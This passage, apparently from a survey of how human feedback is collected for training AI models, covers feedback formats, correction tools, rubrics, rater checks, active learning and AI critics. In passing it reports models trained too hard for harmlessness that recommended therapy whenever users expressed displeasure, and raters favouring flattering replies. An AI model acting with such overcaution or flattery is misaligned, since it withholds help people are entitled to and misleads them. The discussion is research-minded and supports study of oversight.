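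In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated feedback instead of collecting it from people. They used ten control tasks, such as walking robots and motorway driving, where the true reward is known. They simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a score for a whole class of similar situations) and comparisons between two such classes. Each reward model learned from 10,000 examples of one kind.

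The two descriptive formats generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task, and other formats matched or beat ordinary comparisons in every environment. As the researchers added errors, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. Averaging all six reward models worked as well as the best single format on one robot but no better than the average format on another.

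This is better evidence of how much information a format can carry than of which format to use. The software produced each description by averaging the true reward over a cluster of similar moments, but few people could judge the value of a cluster of joint angles. Metz and colleagues say that such descriptions would be hard to collect.

To run the same comparison with people, a researcher needs software that can switch between feedback formats. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) had already built a prototype, *RLHF-Blender*, which lets the researcher turn on any of five kinds of feedback, including slider ratings and drag-and-drop rankings. The software converts every answer into a standard record of the behaviour being judged, the judgement, and details such as the time and the user. The same reward-model code can then read all the records, and the researcher can check whether answers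 get worse as people tire or as the learner improves. Commercial platforms have a similar design. The one described in *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), a report on a programming model, lets people respond with labels, rankings, free text, marked passages, ratings and code, and collects answers from several people for each reply.

### Correcting a reply instead of judging it

Raters who compare answers can only choose among those the model has written, so if it never writes a good answer to some question, the best they can do is pick the least bad one. An alternative is to let raters edit the answers.

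*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared ways of collecting feedback from 21 professional designers on web pages generated by a language model. The designers ranked pairs of pages, wrote comments, sketched on screenshots, or edited the designs directly. The team turned each comment, sketch or edit into a comparison in which an improved page beat the original. Judges agreed with these comparisons more often than with the designers' rankings. Models trained on sketches and edits also produced better pages than models trained on rankings, and the best of them beat GPT-5 with only about 1,500 annotations in total. The better models are stronger evidence for this approach than the higher agreement, which is partly built into the method. Almost anyone will prefer a repaired page to the original, while people can easily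 disagree about two different flawed pages.

*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-correction tool that the Chinese AI company StepFun uses in production. The rater reads a model's reply until the first mistake. Suppose the model is describing a picture and has written "triangles" when the picture also contains other shapes. The rater clicks on the word, sees the model's 20 most likely alternatives and picks "shapes", or types something else if none fits. The software deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text. The rater repeats this until the reply is good enough. Each correction also yields a comparison between the reply before that correction and the final reply.

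The team compared the tool with two standard methods, using three raters and 21 picture-description prompts.

| | Rank four replies | Edit by hand | Correct and continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median time per prompt | 336 s | 681 s | 330 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 684 s | 711 s | 516 s |
| Prompts that yielded a reply good enough to train on | 11 | 21 | 21 |
| Comparisons per prompt | 6 | 0.95 | 7.43 |
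| Workload, as raters scored it from 0 to 10 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

Correcting was faster than editing by hand partly because mistakes often recur. An editor has to find every instance, whereas a model that continues from the corrected text will usually stay consistent with the correction. Corrected replies also stay close to the model's own way of writing. Their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, was within 1% of that of the model's normal output, while that of hand-edited replies was 36% higher. In production, raters typed 0.9% of the words and word fragments in accepted replies and picked another 2.1% from the model's suggestions.

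The exact times mean little because the study had only three raters and was run by the tool's makers. People who compared the finished replies preferred the corrected ones to the hand-edited ones in only 55% of pairs, so the method mainly saves effort. It also needs someone who knows the right word, and the blunt reply to the nervous speaker doesn't contain a wrong word. The reply's problem, if it has one, is its overall tone.

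### Written rules

Instructions can settle much of what raters would otherwise decide for themselves. Raters for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a project on models that handle both images and text, scored helpfulness from 0 to 3 and were told to ignore safety, ethics and any attempt to discourage harm. A simple refusal would normally get 0, even if refusing was wise. This keeps helpfulness separate from safety. If raters combined the two into one score, nobody could tell afterwards whether a low score meant the response was unhelpful or unsafe.

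Developers still have to decide how much each quality counts. Bai and colleagues had separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness, and at an earlier stage many of their trained models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had optimised too hard for harmlessness, and partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The behaviour came from the proportions in which the developers mixed the data, not from any rater's request.

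A rubric makes those proportions explicit. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe one for the AI search feature of RedNote, a Chinese social platform. Some criteria are meant to be non-negotiable, such as factual support, logical consistency and correct format. Others reward usefulness, for instance by favouring replies that put the answer first and don't repeat themselves. Simple programs check the criteria that a program can check, and language models judge the rest. The reward is

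reward = gate × usefulness

where usefulness is a weighted average of the softer scores, and the gate is a geometric mean of the non-negotiable ones, with a small constant added so that a single zero doesn't wipe out the whole reward.

The more non-negotiable criteria this gate contains, the less it penalizes a reply for failing any one of them. Suppose the constant is 0.01 and a reply fails one criterion completely but passes the others perfectly. With two criteria, the gate falls to 0.10 and the reply loses 90% of its reward. With ten, the gate is 0.63, so the reply keeps nearly two thirds. In a live test, the trained model reduced the rate at which users searched again by 2.81%, so the scheme seems to work reasonably well in practice, even though the formula can be much more lenient than a hard constraint is meant to be.

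### Running a collection

Some large companies employ teams of full-time raters, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). Many developers buy comparisons from specialised data companies. Lambert reports that these companies have more customers than they can serve, so they favour those with big budgets and famous names. Lambert also reports that some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that developers have to book raters weeks ahead for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming.

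The developer and the data vendor first agree on instructions, which can be long and cover many priorities and borderline cases. A typical small contract then lasts six weeks and costs about $500,000. At Lambert's estimate of one to ten dollars per comparison, that would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons. The data arrive in weekly batches, and the developer uses the first ones to check how raters have understood the instructions and correct any misunderstandings. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

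Timing matters because developers want on-policy data, meaning judgements of replies from the model they are training or a close relative. Comparisons of another model's replies may concern mistakes that this one never makes. The Pong player of 2017, trained only on early comparisons, failed for a similar reason. Developers therefore train in several rounds and collect new comparisons of the improved model's replies. Meta collected 14 batches for Llama 2. Demonstrations are easier to schedule because a good human-written answer doesn't depend on what the current model would produce.

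This is also why much of the data is wasted. Developers throw out a large part of the early batches because raters were still learning the task. Later batches can become outdated if the training software isn't ready for them, and a team whose model isn't improving may have to keep paying for comparisons of replies it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used to train a final model.

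In a conversation, raters usually judge only the last reply. If they judge every reply, the conversation normally continues from the one they chose, so their choices affect what they see next. People who write the prompts may also favour replies that flatter them. A developer could have somebody else do the judging, but this is hard to do in a live conversation because the person writing the prompts would have to wait for each judgment.

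### Checking the raters

The usual check on annotators is to give several people the same item and compare their answers. This catches carelessness but also penalises people with unusual opinions. Annotators agree between 60% and 75% of the time, so the check can't separate the two very well. Comparisons from ordinary users often have no check. *Users as Annotators* proposes estimating each user's attentiveness from their answers and filtering the data accordingly.

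To get reliable human scores for calibrating their AI judges, RedNote's developers split their raters into two groups. One group scored replies on their own. The other also saw the AI judge's reasoning and citations, which makes subtle fabrications easier to catch but may tempt raters to trust the judge. When the groups disagreed, senior experts decided. This costs more than a simple majority vote, but the disagreements show where the judge's reasoning either helped or misled raters.

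Raters may also use a chatbot to do the work without saying so. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West used keystroke records and a program that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task. The study was small and its subjects were paid to write, so the figure doesn't carry over to professional raters who compare replies. But neither method would be much use for detecting chatbot use by raters who only click on A or B.

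Agreement checks might also miss raters who submit a model's answers as their own. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched the majority of human raters 60.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for another human. The model declared ties in 47% of comparisons, against 31% for people, so frequent ties might expose a rater who passed on its answers, but only on a scale that allows ties.

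### Dividing the work between people and models

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let raters use language models openly. Their company, Skywork AI, gathered 40 million comparisons from public data sets, many of them labelled by machines and of doubtful quality, and set out to pick out the good ones.

A language model first wrote a short profile of each comparison in the starting pool, stating the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good reply should offer, and how to judge that pair. For a small set of comparisons, human raters corrected the profiles and chose the winning replies, producing the "gold" labels. Language models supplied the more numerous "silver" labels.

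The team then ran eight rounds of the same procedure. In each round, they trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold comparison the model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar comparisons from the unchecked pool. When it was right, they retrieved fewer, for example three if it had given the correct reply a 69% chance and one if it had given it 95%. Several language models labelled the retrieved comparisons by majority vote, after seeing similar examples that humans had labelled. This stage produced about a million comparisons.

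The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of comparisons without human involvement. A comparison could stay if the reward model agreed with the published winner; otherwise, the language models decided. Another reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, filtered the comparisons further, leaving about 26 million. The team also tried reversing the winners in the 14 million rejected comparisons and adding them back. This raised their best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the published labels had the wrong winner.

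Human judgement shaped most of this data indirectly, through examples and filters, but it still seems to have been essential. In a test of one round, filtering by language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while filtering by humans improved it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples recovered 0.9 points.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much help the raters needed. The same people labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions.

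| What the raters had | Reward model's average score |
| --- | --- |
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 |
| The profile of the comparison as well | 72.1 |
| The profile, search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets before any labelling already differed by up to 0.6 points. That variation could explain the gain from unaided raters, but not the larger gain from raters who used search and language models. These raters had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but the rules forbade leaving the whole decision to a model.

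Several of the benchmarks test whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer, a task where a search engine helps. The result is therefore good evidence that raters should check facts and run code, but much weaker evidence that tools help people express what they like. Raters can't use a search engine to find out whether a frightened speaker needs sympathy, and if a chatbot offers its opinion, they may adopt it in place of their own. Other work examines that risk, as well as displays designed to aid judgement.

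The team still counts all of this as human annotation because a person makes the final decision. By that standard, "human data" can range from a rater's unaided first impression to a rater's approval of a chatbot's verdict.

### What developers disclose

Current models learn from a mixture of human judgements, AI judgements and automatic checks. At StepFun, for example, people correct replies written mostly by a model. At RedNote, experts calibrate AI judges, which supply the rewards together with a set of programmed rules. Automatic checks can also produce comparisons without any rater. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish twice, once requiring every sentence to start with the letter g and once without that requirement. The developer then records the first poem as the preferred response to the request with the requirement.

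Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data for the leading chatbots is unknown. He says that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular ones, and that much human effort now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. Models with openly available weights are not much better documented, and as of 2026 none has been released with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Nvidia's HelpSteer series of public data sets comes closest. Developers aren't always free to publish their data, because data companies' standard contracts often prohibit it.

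Developers say more about what they want from their models than about how they collect preference data. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges replies against a written list of principles. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents on how their models should behave. But readers can't tell from a list of principles who judged the replies, what instructions the judges had, or what happened when they disagreed.

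In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat RLHF as a kind of survey. They checked OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards for what a survey researcher would expect to know: whom the developers asked and how they worded the questions. They conclude that developers currently disclose too little to show whether deployed systems reflect a range of views. Their main concern is how raters are chosen and instructed, because developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements. If a chatbot answers the nervous speaker with sympathy, an outsider usually can't find out whether raters preferred that, the instructions required it, or another model decided it.

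## Which questions should the tool ask?

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, imagine a household robot that must learn how fast its owner wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Suppose it shows a speed and asks whether that is too fast. If it always tries the middle of the remaining range, seven reliable answers narrow the range to less than 0.1 metres per second. If it tries speeds at random, it needs about 200 answers to narrow the range to 0.1, because earlier answers already imply most of the later ones.

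Random comparisons of chatbot replies waste raters' time. If a reward model already gives a sensible reply a 99% chance of beating gibberish, it learns almost nothing when a rater agrees. Active learning instead chooses the questions whose answers would teach the model most. The software collects many candidate pairs, estimates how useful an answer to each would be, shows a rater the pair with the highest estimate, updates the reward model, and repeats. This method chooses from ready-made comparisons, whereas a language model can also write its own open-ended questions.

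### What an answer is worth

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty and a certain outcome has none. For a choice between two options with chances p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A question's expected information gain is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's values.

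Suppose the learner thinks the nervous speaker is equally likely to want sympathy or brisk advice. Reply A is warm and reply B is blunt. A speaker who wants sympathy would choose A with probability 0.9, and one who wants brisk advice would choose it with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the learner has one bit of uncertainty about the answer. If the learner knew what the speaker wanted, 0.47 bits would remain, because speakers sometimes choose the reply that doesn't match what they want. The answer therefore gives the learner, on average, 0.53 bits of information about what the speaker wants.

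| Chance of A if the speaker wants sympathy | Chance of A if the speaker wants advice | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty that would remain | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The answer in the third row is as hard to predict as the one in the first, but it doesn't help choose between the hypotheses because both predict the same 50/50 odds. A tool that only looks for unpredictable answers would rate the two questions equally.

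### Disagreement among reward models

A large neural network doesn't come with a list of hypotheses, but a simple substitute is to train several reward models on the same task and treat each as one hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017. They drew many pairs of clips, had every model predict which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, they would choose a pair where three models put the chance that a person prefers clip A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 over a pair where all three put it at 0.5. The method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than random selection.

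Training many full-sized reward models takes a lot of compute, so *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) attaches a set of small networks to one frozen language model. Each small network scores every reply. The average is the predicted score, and the standard deviation is a measure of uncertainty. For each prompt, 30 language models write replies, a selection rule uses the scores and uncertainties to pick two of them, and a judge labels the pair. After each batch, the small networks train on all the labels collected so far. Networks trained on the same labels can still agree on a wrong score.

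### Removing wrong hypotheses

In robotics, the standard starting point is volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues introduced for learning from comparisons in 2017. The designer assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. Each possible set of weights is a hypothesis, and the software keeps a sample of plausible ones. For each pair of robot paths it could ask the person to compare, it calculates how likely each answer is under each hypothesis. Once the person answers, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. The "volume removed" is the total probability lost before rescaling, and the software picks the question that should remove the most. According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), Sadigh and colleagues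 showed that choosing questions one at a time this way comes with theoretical guarantees.

Bıyık and colleagues found a basic flaw in this measure. The two hypotheses about the speaker each start at 0.5. If the speaker chooses A in the first row of the table, the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.05, which add up to 0.5. In the third row they become 0.25 and 0.25, which also add up to 0.5. Both questions remove half the volume, although the one in the third row leaves the hypotheses equally likely, as they were before. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the person two identical paths is always an optimal question by this measure. Volume removal works in practice because the search software usually gets stuck before it finds that optimum.

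Their alternative is to maximise information gain, which takes about as much computing. They tested it with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks, and volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart. They also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned through information gain on the two simulated tasks, the only ones where the researchers asked for this preference. These experiments compared information gain with another active method, not with random questions. In simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

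### Planning questions like experiments

Statisticians have a related theory for planning experiments, which uses Fisher information. This measures how precisely one observation can pin down an unknown quantity. Suppose a reward model has a single unknown weight, for how much people value warmth, and two replies differ by d in warmth. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison provides

information = p(1 − p) × d²

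where p is the chance that the rater picks the warmer reply. The first part is largest when the answer is a coin toss, and the second when the replies are very different. If the true weight is 1, the numbers work out like this:

| Difference in warmth | Chance of choosing the warmer reply | Information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

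The best comparison is one that raters would answer the same way about 92% of the time. The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* recommend asking questions whose answers are most uncertain, with a probability near 50%. This works for an exam in which questions differ only in difficulty, but it is a poor guide to choosing pairs of replies. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies Fisher information to reward models built from language models, favours pairs with moderate reward differences.

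Real reward models have thousands of weights, so the information becomes a matrix. The most common rule, D-optimal design, picks the pair that most reduces the volume of the region where the true weights could plausibly lie. One more comparison is worth

log(1 + p(1 − p) × V)

where V is the variance of the learner's estimate of the gap between the two scores. Suppose p is 0.5 and V is 4, so a comparison is worth log 2, or 0.69. The answer halves V, so a second comparison of the same kind is worth only log 1.5, or 0.41. This pushes the software towards varied questions without a separate rule for variety. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend this approach from pairs to longer lists of answers.

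### Choosing comparisons for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, and the language model it trains has billions of parameters, too many for an exact calculation. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the problem by treating everything except the last layer as fixed. Each reply is then represented by a list of 4,096 numbers, and a version of the D-optimal rule applies. The algorithm starts with a pool of prompts, each with two replies. It estimates p from the model it is training, picks the most valuable pair, requests a label and updates its uncertainty estimate.

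They prove that the largest error in the model's predictions shrinks roughly in proportion to d/√n, where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. But with 4,096 features, d/√n doesn't fall below 1 until n reaches nearly 17 million, so the proof is more useful for understanding the trend than for deciding how many comparisons to collect. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that guarantees of this type mainly cover the worst case and ignore how hard the particular problem is.

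*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes a simpler method, in which people label a pair of replies only when the model is unsure which one they would prefer. Otherwise, the model trains on its own prediction as though a person had given it. This requires fewer human labels, but the model's confident mistakes become unchecked training data.

### How much does it save?

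| Study | Task | Who answered | Baseline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Four robot tasks | Simulated users | Volume removal | Faster learning on all four |
| Kveton and colleagues | Simple model of image features | Simulated | Random | Same maximum error with under a quarter of the data |
| Kveton and colleagues | Two small language models | Stored labels | Random and two active methods | More confident predictions, no clear trend in accuracy |
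| Melikidze and colleagues | DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model | A language model | Random | 5,000–10,000 chosen pairs beat 60,000 random ones |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Reward model | A language model | Full data set without active selection | 40,000 chosen pairs needed to match it |
| Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat* | DPO on four models of up to 7 billion parameters | AI judges | Random | No consistent gain |

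None of these results measures how many answers from real people active learning saved. The saving in the second row is in computing time, not labels, because that version of the algorithm already has every label and only decides which ones to train on. The version that asks for new labels also beat random selection on the same task, though by less.

The Stanford slides state that well-chosen comparisons "can save 80% of annotation cost", without citing a study, task or baseline. Melikidze and colleagues needed 83% to 92% fewer labels with DPO but only about a third fewer with a reward model, and Oh and colleagues found no saving. An 80% saving is therefore possible under good conditions, but developers should not budget for it. Generating the replies to compare also costs money. Melikidze and colleagues generated replies from 30 models for every prompt, which makes sense when experts do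 the labelling but much less when each label from an AI judge costs under a cent.

The results for different selection rules are more surprising than the main saving. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the rule picks a pair | After DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
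| Two replies that are both likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| A likely best reply and a likely worst one | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A large model's reply and a small model's, with the large one always winning | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For DPO, asking about the most uncertain comparison was worse than asking at random, and for the reward model it was no better than random, given the normal variation between runs. Pairs with a large predicted gap worked best, presumably because the labels were less noisy. The last rule did best of all after DPO, even though it asks people no questions. It can't have learned what any particular rater values, so much of the gain from DPO here probably came from a general contrast between good and bad writing. It also did poorly on the reward model benchmark and with two alternatives to DPO. A developer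 who wants a better chatbot may therefore need different questions from one who wants to know what people value.

Oh and colleagues selected prompts on which the model's replies were most unpredictable, then the pairs of replies with the largest gap in score. This method resembles the successful rules above, but it didn't consistently improve win rates, and each round took about 20 times as long. The results may differ because Melikidze and colleagues chose among 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues chose among several replies from the model in training, where even the best and worst may be fairly similar. Developers who require on-policy data are in a situation closer to that of Oh and colleagues.

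The one exception came when the small model Gemma-2B trained on random pairs for harmlessness. Some runs collapsed, and with one of the judges the model lost an average of nearly ten points on general benchmarks, while it lost nothing with active selection. Two stronger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, showed much smaller differences. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and no model above 7 billion parameters, so a better method might still help, or a frontier model might behave differently.

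### What can go wrong

As the robot closes in on its owner's preferred speed, it ends up asking whether 4.9 metres per second is better than 5.1. A reliable answer would be useful, but the owner can't see the difference. Choosing questions by information gain avoids many such questions because the measure subtracts the person's own uncertainty about the answer. Adding an "about equal" button also helps. With Bıyık and colleagues' settings, their model predicts that people will press it 46% of the time when two options are equally good and they would otherwise have to guess.

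Neither remedy accounts for the rater's effort. Two long computer programs may have very different scores and still take half an hour to compare. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for effort from each question's information gain, and stop when no remaining question gains more than its penalty. Someone still has to set that penalty by deciding how many bits of information justify a minute of a rater's time.

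Active selection also produces an unrepresentative sample. If the software keeps choosing unusual medical questions, its data can't show how well the reward model handles ordinary requests, so the developer needs a separate random sample for testing. The Stanford textbook that accompanies the slides warns in its conclusion that optimising for efficiency may systematically underserve minorities. This could happen, for example, if half the raters firmly prefer sympathy and half firmly prefer brisk advice. A reward model with one score per reply will learn to score the two equally. Every hypothesis then predicts a 0.5 chance that a rater prefers either one, so the information gain drops to zero and the software stops asking, even though the raters disagree.

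All of these calculations depend on the choice model. In the first example, the learner assumes that the speaker's answer is 90% reliable. If the speaker is clicking at random, one click still moves the learner from 50% to 90% confidence in one of the hypotheses. A systematic error is worse, because the software uses the same wrong assumption to interpret the answers and to choose the next question. In the delivery game, software that assumed people choose by partial return would choose pairs that seemed informative about coins, while people were judging which route was better. Mixing in some random questions is slightly less efficient, but it gives the developer a chance to notice that people's answers don't match the predictions.

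## Can better displays and AI assistance improve people's judgements?

Choosing an informative question does little good if the rater misreads the options. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) studied where people go wrong by having 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can from a crowded table to a bin, then reviewing a recording of the session with each of them. One participant at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure because the robot probably couldn't pick it up again. Later he saw the robot do so and changed his priorities, so his early and late answers used different criteria. Another participant missed a small collision between the can and the table, and a third called the work "incredibly tedious".

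Long chatbot replies cause similar trouble, because a rater has to remember one reply while reading the next. Three recent tools change the display and are meant to make comparison easier. FARPLS, which Lyu and colleagues built after their interviews, adds measurements to the robot videos. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) breaks chatbot replies into short claims. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets people judge whole groups of robot clips at once. Shi, who proposed the five-part framework, worked on the last two. Each team tested its display against a plain side-by-side comparison.

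| Study | People | Quality of answers, plain → new display | Time | Mental effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues | 160 | Agreement with stored labels: 61.6% → 66.3% | 18 seconds longer per comparison | Not measured |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | 10 | Wrong comparisons: 12.8% → 10.8% | Same time, 86.7% more comparisons | Higher, by participants' accounts |
| Lyu and colleagues | 42 | Same answer when a pair came up again: 79% → 89% | 39% longer | No significant difference |

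### Splitting replies into claims

DxHF uses GPT-4 to split each sentence in the two replies into claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films becomes separate claims about acting, writing and directing. A second model estimates how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the display shows less relevant claims in paler grey. A line labelled with a keyword joins similar claims across the two replies. Pointing at a claim highlights its counterpart and the original sentence. Raters can still read the full replies and can collapse the claims.

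Each of the 160 crowdworkers judged five comparisons with DxHF and five without it. The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among the 138 who said they were not fully certain.

The stored labels come from the Anthropic data that Bai and colleagues collected, where researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. "Accuracy" here means agreement with an earlier rater, who may have been careless too. The study also used only ten comparisons, each between replies of similar length and none requiring specialist knowledge. A large gain on one or two comparisons could account for the whole average gain, so the result may not hold for other questions.

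If the gain is real, it takes fairly little extra time. The obvious alternative is to ask more people. If raters match the label 61.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority of three will match it about 67% of the time, roughly as often as one person using DxHF. But the two extra raters would need at least 20 seconds in total, because the study excluded anyone who answered in under ten seconds, and they'd probably need much longer. Real raters also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a majority vote less useful.

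A second experiment, with 36 people, removed either the links or the grey shading. Agreement was 66.7% with both, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the shading. Each figure is based on 108 answers, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues say that DxHF is a poor fit for judging tone, style or coherence. For example, when the two replies to the nervous speaker are split into claims, both contain the same advice, to practise and then rest, and most of what distinguishes them is lost. The shading is another concern, because a model determines which claims stand out before the rater starts reading.

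### Judging groups of clips

Kompatscher and colleagues designed software to collect more comparisons per minute of a rater's time. It groups clips of a simulated robot by similarity in a ring-shaped chart, with single clips on the inside and larger groups towards the outside. The rater selects two groups, watches them side by side, removes any clip that doesn't belong, and picks the better group. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, on which several reward models disagree, and coloured lines mark comparisons the rater has already made.

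The software turns one decision about two groups of clips into several comparisons between individual clips. With groups of six and four, pairing every clip in one group with every clip in the other would give 24 comparisons, but the software makes only six, enough to use each clip at least once. When the team tried using all the pairs, the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

The ten participants all had at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning. They spent 21 minutes with each display teaching a one-legged robot to hop forwards. The robots trained through the group display scored higher on average (1,043 against 648) and did better in seven of the ten sessions, but with so few people the difference wasn't statistically significant.

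The 86.7% increase in comparisons provides less than 86.7% more information, because many of the comparisons come from the same decision. The team's simulations support this. When the software chose the groups and the number of comparisons was the same, groups gave worse results than ordinary pairs. Results improved when simulated raters chose their own groups, but they were not significantly better than with pairs.

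The paper's most prominent figure, a 69% improvement in the robots' scores, also comes from simulated raters. These raters picked groups using the true scores, which a real person exploring the chart can't see. The chart works best with fewer than 200 clips, and Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that the design would scale to the range of text a language model can write.

### Measuring what people overlook

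FARPLS calculates eleven kinds of feature for each robot video, including collisions, path length, smoothness, contact force and power use. Buttons take raters to key moments, such as a collision or the robot letting go of the can. A chart shows how each video's most unusual feature compares with the rest of the collection. The software starts with varied pairs so that raters learn early what the robot can do. About every ten pairs, it repeats an old one, then praises raters who give the same answer and suggests a break to those who don't.

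In the study, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 used a plain display. Each judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats, so the improvement was about one more consistent answer out of ten. People using FARPLS also found it easier to settle on criteria and were less bored.

Among the people with the plain display, 18 overlooked power use and 14 overlooked contact force, neither of which a video can show. Eight overlooked the angle of the robot's grip on the can, even though the angle was visible. Yet the plain-display group was about as confident in its answers as the people using FARPLS, so asking raters how sure they are is a poor way to find out what they have missed.

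Consistency is also a weaker standard than accuracy. Someone who always picks the video with fewer collision buttons will be consistent, whether or not they care much about collisions. Showing people eleven features may remind them of what matters to them or supply criteria they would never have used. The delivery game raised a similar worry, since displaying each clip's score shifted people's choices towards that score. Only the FARPLS group received the praise and the reminders, so the study can't separate their effect from that of the measurements. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the answers, so nobody knows whether the extra consistency would have improved a robot.

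### Critics

All three displays leave the rater to find the faults, but a language model can look for them instead. Saunders and colleagues tried model-written critiques in 2022. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a system that takes a question and an answer and comments on passages it flags as possibly faulty.

To collect data for it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they had inserted the bugs themselves, they knew what a good critique ought to mention. They also recorded separately whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, since an overall ranking alone would have combined these qualities. One critique may find a serious bug but add a false claim, while another makes two correct but trivial complaints, and it isn't obvious which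 is better.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. This is disappointing if the person is there to catch what the model misses. The paper also cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people have more trouble adding anything useful when the AI alone already does better than they do.

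### When a person and a model beat either alone

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for a way around this in fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences from replies by the company's Gemini models, each with a reference accuracy label from high-quality raters. Their AI checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times and takes the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of usable runs that agree with that verdict.

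The AI checker was more accurate than people overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. The team therefore gave those sentences to people and kept the checker's verdict on the rest.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
| --- | --- |
| Individual people | 75.1% |
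| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |
| The same, without the evidence, after people had more practice | 90.3% |

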